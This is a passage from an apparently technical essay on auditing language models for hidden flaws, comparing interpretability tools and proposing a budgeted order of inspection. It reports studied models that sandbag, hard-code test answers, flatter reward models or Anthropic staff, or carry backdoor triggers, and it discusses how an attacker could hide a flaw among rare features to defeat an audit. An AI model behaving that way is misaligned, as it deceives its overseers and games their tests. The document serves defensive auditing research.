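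The SAE tool showed the agent the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 general prompts, after filtering out tokens whose features had no common theme. It helped little overall. Its best result came on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 without the tool. With each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs on that model.

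Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped uncover this, perhaps because general prompts didn't activate the relevant features. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this and found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. Microsoft's backdoor scanner similarly relies on triggers appearing in the text that models generate.

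The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to test cases, and the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the current best, so a stronger agent might make better use of the same features.

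Black-box tools have an advantage when a model's output reveals its flaw. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their real rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently gave a false one. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted the model's other decisions.

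| Information added to the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Best attribution method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

When the explanations were missing or false, attribution was the most useful tool, and SAE features added nothing. Its advantage over using no tool grew to about ten points when there were only three decisions to learn from, so an auditor with only a few odd replies to explain should try attribution early. But Zhong and colleagues applied attribution directly to the words of the prompt, so their result supports ranking parts of the input more than ranking SAE latents.

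How much a tool helps also depends on the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that all three internal tools helped an agent find planted racial biases in clinical test models, but that steering made the agent worse at finding age biases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that gains measured on planted behaviors may not carry over to those that arise naturally.

### Translating activations into words

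A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences, so it doesn't need a dictionary of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, *V*, turns activations **x** into a description, and the second, *R*, tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training minimizes the average of

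$$L = \|\mathbf{x} - R(V(\mathbf{x}))\|^2$$

A description has to contain accurate information about the activations for the second copy to rebuild them well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the NLA on a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to please reward models. They trained the NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the documents about reward model errors. Without access to training data, an agent with only the NLA and chat could find the hidden objective, which a human team under the same restriction had failed to do. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward model biases.

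The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the experiment. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but did not show the agent the general concept of reward model bias. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the incriminating documents and failed with one trained without them. An auditor who doesn't have those documents would therefore be better off with an NLA.

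The NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had already learned about the invented errors. This advantage is fair, since anyone with the weights can make such a copy. But the results also depend on the choice of layer. When an NLA was trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned specific biases but never the general idea of reward model errors. NLA descriptions often include false details, though broad themes and claims that recur across neighboring tokens are more reliable.

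The experiment also shows that a wrong guess about where to look can make an audit less effective. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the training data. The incriminating documents were in the pretraining data, but agents with access to everything mostly searched data from later training stages because they expected the problem to have started there.

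### Known and unknown targets

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for unknown targets and simpler tools for known ones. When the target is known, the auditor supplies the concept, for example by asking whether a reply is deceptive. A probe can then use everything in the activations, whereas an SAE's reconstruction loses some of that information. If the auditor still has to find the concept, an SAE can supply a list of candidates to check against the text or the model's behavior. An unreliable latent does less damage here because the later check can expose it.

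The blind audits partly support this distinction. Sandbagging was a known target, and deception probes gave better evidence of it than transcripts, though they raised false alarms. The hidden objective was an unknown target, and an SAE helped the best team find it. But the SAE in the NLA experiment didn't show the crucial concept, and the agent in the programming case saw relevant features and drew the wrong conclusion.

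Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the most important problems may involve known concepts, and that better SAEs may become competitive on those too. Many of an auditor's main worries, such as deception and biological weapons, are known concepts. It makes sense to handle these with probes and direct tests, and to save most feature inspections for problems that nobody has specified.

### A priority score

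To compare inspections of different features, an auditor can give each feature *i* a score:

$$\text{priority}_i = \frac{p_i \, q_i \, h_i}{c_i}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the feature is part of a dangerous flaw, *q* is the chance that an inspector recognizes the flaw if it is there, *h* is the harm averted by finding it, and *c* is the cost of the inspection.

Most of this score comes from search theory, which the US Navy used in 1968 to find a lost submarine. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) considers a target hidden in one of several boxes. Searching a box takes time *t* and, if the target is there, finds it with probability *q*. The searcher minimizes the expected search time by always choosing the box with the highest *pq*/*t*, where *p* is the current probability that the box contains the target.

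For example, suppose one box takes an hour to search and has a 10 percent chance of yielding the target, while another takes six hours and has a 30 percent chance. Searching the quick box first delays the slow one by an hour, which adds an expected 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 hours. Searching the slow box first adds 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 hours. The quick box should therefore come first, even though the slow one is more likely to yield the target. Auditors also need to include harm in the score because some flaws are more serious than others.

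Activation frequency affects the score only indirectly. A rare feature may have a low *p* because it is one of millions of candidates, a low *q* because the inspector has few examples of it, and a high *c* because examples take a lot of work to collect. The harm *h* can be large or small at any frequency.

An auditor can estimate *q* by planting flaws in copies of the model and counting how often inspectors recognize them. Estimating *p* takes more guesswork, so it helps to check whether a different guess would change the order of work.

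### A worked budget

In this invented example, a model has one flaw, which involves one feature, and an auditor can make 2,000 inspections. Each inspection uses the same amount of the budget, and finding the flaw prevents the same amount of harm whichever feature it involves. The auditor can inspect common features, rare features, or a list from model diffing of the features that changed most during training.

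| Group | Features | Chance that the group contains the flaw | Chance of recognizing it | Share inspected | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10,000 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 3.2% |
| Rare | 10 million | 50% | 40% | 0.02% | 0.004% |
| Changed in training | 2,000 | 60% | 60% | 100% | 36% |

The last column is the product of the three percentages before it. The chances that the groups contain the flaw add up to more than 100 percent because a feature on the changed list may also be common or rare.

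On these assumptions, an inspection is about 11 times as likely to succeed in the changed list as in the common group, and 800 times as likely to succeed in the common group as in the rare group. The rare group is 2.5 times as likely as the common group to contain the flaw, but the flaw is half as likely to be recognized there, which reduces the advantage to a factor of 1.25. The rare group also has 1,000 times as many features, and 1,000 divided by 1.25 gives the 800-fold difference.

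### When the order changes

The next table shows the chance of success under different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Common | Rare | Changed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 0.004% | 36% |
| The flaw is very probably rare (95% rare, 1% common) | 0.16% | 0.008% | 36% |
| A filter cuts the rare group to 12,500 features and keeps the flaw | 3.2% | 3.2% | 36% |
| A filter cuts the rare group to 2,000 features and keeps the flaw | 3.2% | 20% | 36% |
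| The 2,000-feature filter also raises recognition to 80% | 3.2% | 40% | 36% |
| The flaw probably dates from pretraining (2% on the changed list) | 3.2% | 0.004% | 1.2% |

Even an auditor who is 95 percent sure that the flaw is in a rare feature should start with the common features if they can't narrow down the rare ones. For a rare feature to be as likely to contain the flaw as a common one, a filter has to raise its chance 800-fold. Cutting the ten million rare features to 12,500 does this if the filter always keeps the flaw. If the filter loses the flaw half the time, it has to cut them to 6,250.

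AI models could filter the rare features by reading all of them. Suppose a model flags the flawed feature half the time and also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless features. It would flag about 10,000 features, people could check a fifth of them, and the chance of success would be about 2 percent. If the model flagged only 1 in 10,000 harmless features, people could check all of the roughly 1,000 flagged features, and the chance would rise to 10 percent. Whether to start with rare or common features could therefore depend on how often the model flags harmless ones, provided the SAE has learned the rare flawed feature.

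Even without a filter, the rare group also has the higher score if a flaw in it would do more than 800 times as much damage as one in the common group. That difference is plausible if the rare flaw produces weapon instructions and the common one produces slight flattery. It is less convincing as a reason to spend the money, because the chance of finding the rare flaw would still be only 0.004 percent.

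The order can change during the audit too. If a group contains the flaw with probability *p*, and a full inspection that would recognize it with probability *q* finds nothing, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

If an inspector checks the whole changed list and doesn't find the flaw, the chance that the flaw is on it falls from 60 to 37.5 percent. A second inspection would then have a 22.5 percent chance of success, making it a much better choice than moving on to common features. However, Lidbetter assumes that a second search is independent of the first, while an inspector who rereads the same labels will probably make the same mistake, so the second inspection should use a different method, such as steering the model with each feature.

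An attacker who knows the auditor's order of work can try to defeat it. In Lidbetter's simplest case, a hider chooses one of several boxes, all boxes take the same time to search, and searching the right box always succeeds. The hider does best by choosing at random, and the searcher can do no better than search in a random order. If an attacker could choose at random among all the common and rare features, the flaw would be in a rare one 99.9 percent of the time. Setting aside 100 inspections for random rare features would barely help, because they would cover only 1 in 100,000 of them. This case is extreme, since training limits where an attacker can put a flaw, but it is a good reason to put money into methods that don't depend on a feature list, such as searching the training data or trying to extract the trigger.

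An auditor can decide when to stop by comparing the expected value of the next inspection with its cost. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of containing the flaw, missing the flaw would cost $100 million, and each inspection costs $20. Under the original assumptions, an inspection is worth about $1,800 on the changed list, $160 in the common group and 20 cents in the rare group. The auditor should stop before inspecting unfiltered rare features, which would be worth inspecting only if a missed flaw cost more than $10 billion.

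An audit that finds nothing provides limited reassurance. If the audit had a 36 percent chance of finding a flaw when one exists, finding nothing lowers the chance that the model has one from 10 percent to 6.6 percent.

### An order of work for three auditors

The right order depends on what the auditor can access. The table gives one possible split of 2,000 inspections. The numbers are a judgment based on the evidence, not the result of an experiment.

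| Features to inspect | Developer with checkpoints and data | Outside evaluator with weights only | Buyer of a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed most in training | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest attribution on suspicious replies | 400 | 1,200 | 200 |
| More active on safety tests than on ordinary chat | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| Most common | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| Rare, without a filter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
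| Left unspent | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |

### The developer

A developer should begin with black-box tests and a search of the training data. Both use less of the budget than inspecting features, and the only team that failed in the hidden-objective game was the one without access to the data. The search should cover pretraining data as well as data from later stages, since the agents in the NLA experiment did worse when they focused on later stages.

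The changed list comes next. The top of a ranked list usually deserves more attention than the bottom, so the split above assigns 1,200 inspections to the top of this list and the rest to other groups. Anything suspicious should be tested with steering or ablation before the developer acts on it. The 400 inspections for suspicious replies can also cover flaws from pretraining that the changed list misses. When nobody can explain a reply, an NLA can suggest hypotheses to test against the training data.

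The most common features come later because many of them concern grammar or format. A developer can reuse notes on these features for later versions of the same model, after checking that training hasn't changed what the features do. Rare features are worth inspecting when an auditor has narrowed them down using text on a dangerous subject, a flagged transcript or a reliable AI reader.

The developer should also run the whole procedure on copies of the model with planted flaws, using inspectors who don't know what the flaws are. If they find four of ten flaws, the procedure detects roughly 40 percent of flaws of that kind. The developer can stop inspecting when every suspicious behavior has a tested explanation and another black-box test would be more useful than another inspection. If a serious behavior still has no explanation when the money runs out, the developer should delay the release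 or restrict what the model can do.

### The outside evaluator

An evaluator who has only the weights, with no training data to search and no earlier checkpoint to compare, is in much the same position as the blue team in the sandbagging game. The best starting point is the black-box tools that did well in AuditBench, especially having the model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation. These can reveal both odd behavior and the context that triggers it.

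An evaluator who has the weights can also fine-tune the model. If the concern is a hidden dangerous ability, the evaluator should train the model briefly on correct answers to the relevant test and then measure it again. Training on one correct example was enough to restore full performance in Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers. This training sometimes improved honest models too, by 10 points in one case, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. Safety decisions should still be based on the higher score, whatever caused the earlier low one.

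Probes can check for other known concerns, such as deception. For unknown ones, the evaluator should collect suspicious replies, use attribution to rank the features that contributed to them, and test the top features by ablation. Comparing feature activity on safety tests and ordinary chat can add candidates that a list of the most active features would miss. If the model is closely related to an open one, the evaluator may be able to use public SAEs instead of training new ones, though these may lack features that the audited model gained in later training.

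The evaluator needs a reference model that is known to be honest, because almost any model can look suspicious under close inspection. The evaluator should drop any method that flags the reference model as often as the model under audit. The audit should end when the agreed hours run out or when the remaining methods no longer change the evaluator's estimate. If the audit has found nothing by then, the report should list the tests performed and their measured detection rates, but should not certify the model as safe.

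### The buyer

Unlike the others, a company that downloads a model can choose a different one, so it can avoid a flaw without understanding it. It should first check that its files match those released by the original developer. If someone has modified the model and the original is available, the company can compare the two and use its inspections on the features that changed. The split in the table is for a company that has no trustworthy original.

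The buyer should then run a backdoor scanner and black-box tests based on its own planned use. For example, a hospital should test medical advice in the languages its patients speak, and a software company should test the model's code for security holes. Inspecting features makes sense mainly when one of these tests turns up a reply the buyer can't explain. Even then, 200 inspections may be too many if another model would do the job equally well.

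The buyer can also lower *h*, the harm a flaw could do, by restricting what the model can access. A model without access to the customer database can't leak it, even if someone has planted a trigger to make it do so. Restricting access may therefore reduce the risk more cheaply than searching for the trigger.

The buyer should stop auditing and reject the model as soon as a test confirms a backdoor or finds dangerous behavior that nobody can explain. If the tests find nothing, the buyer should stop when another round would cost more than switching models or restricting access further. Most buyers will reach that point long before they have inspected 2,000 features.
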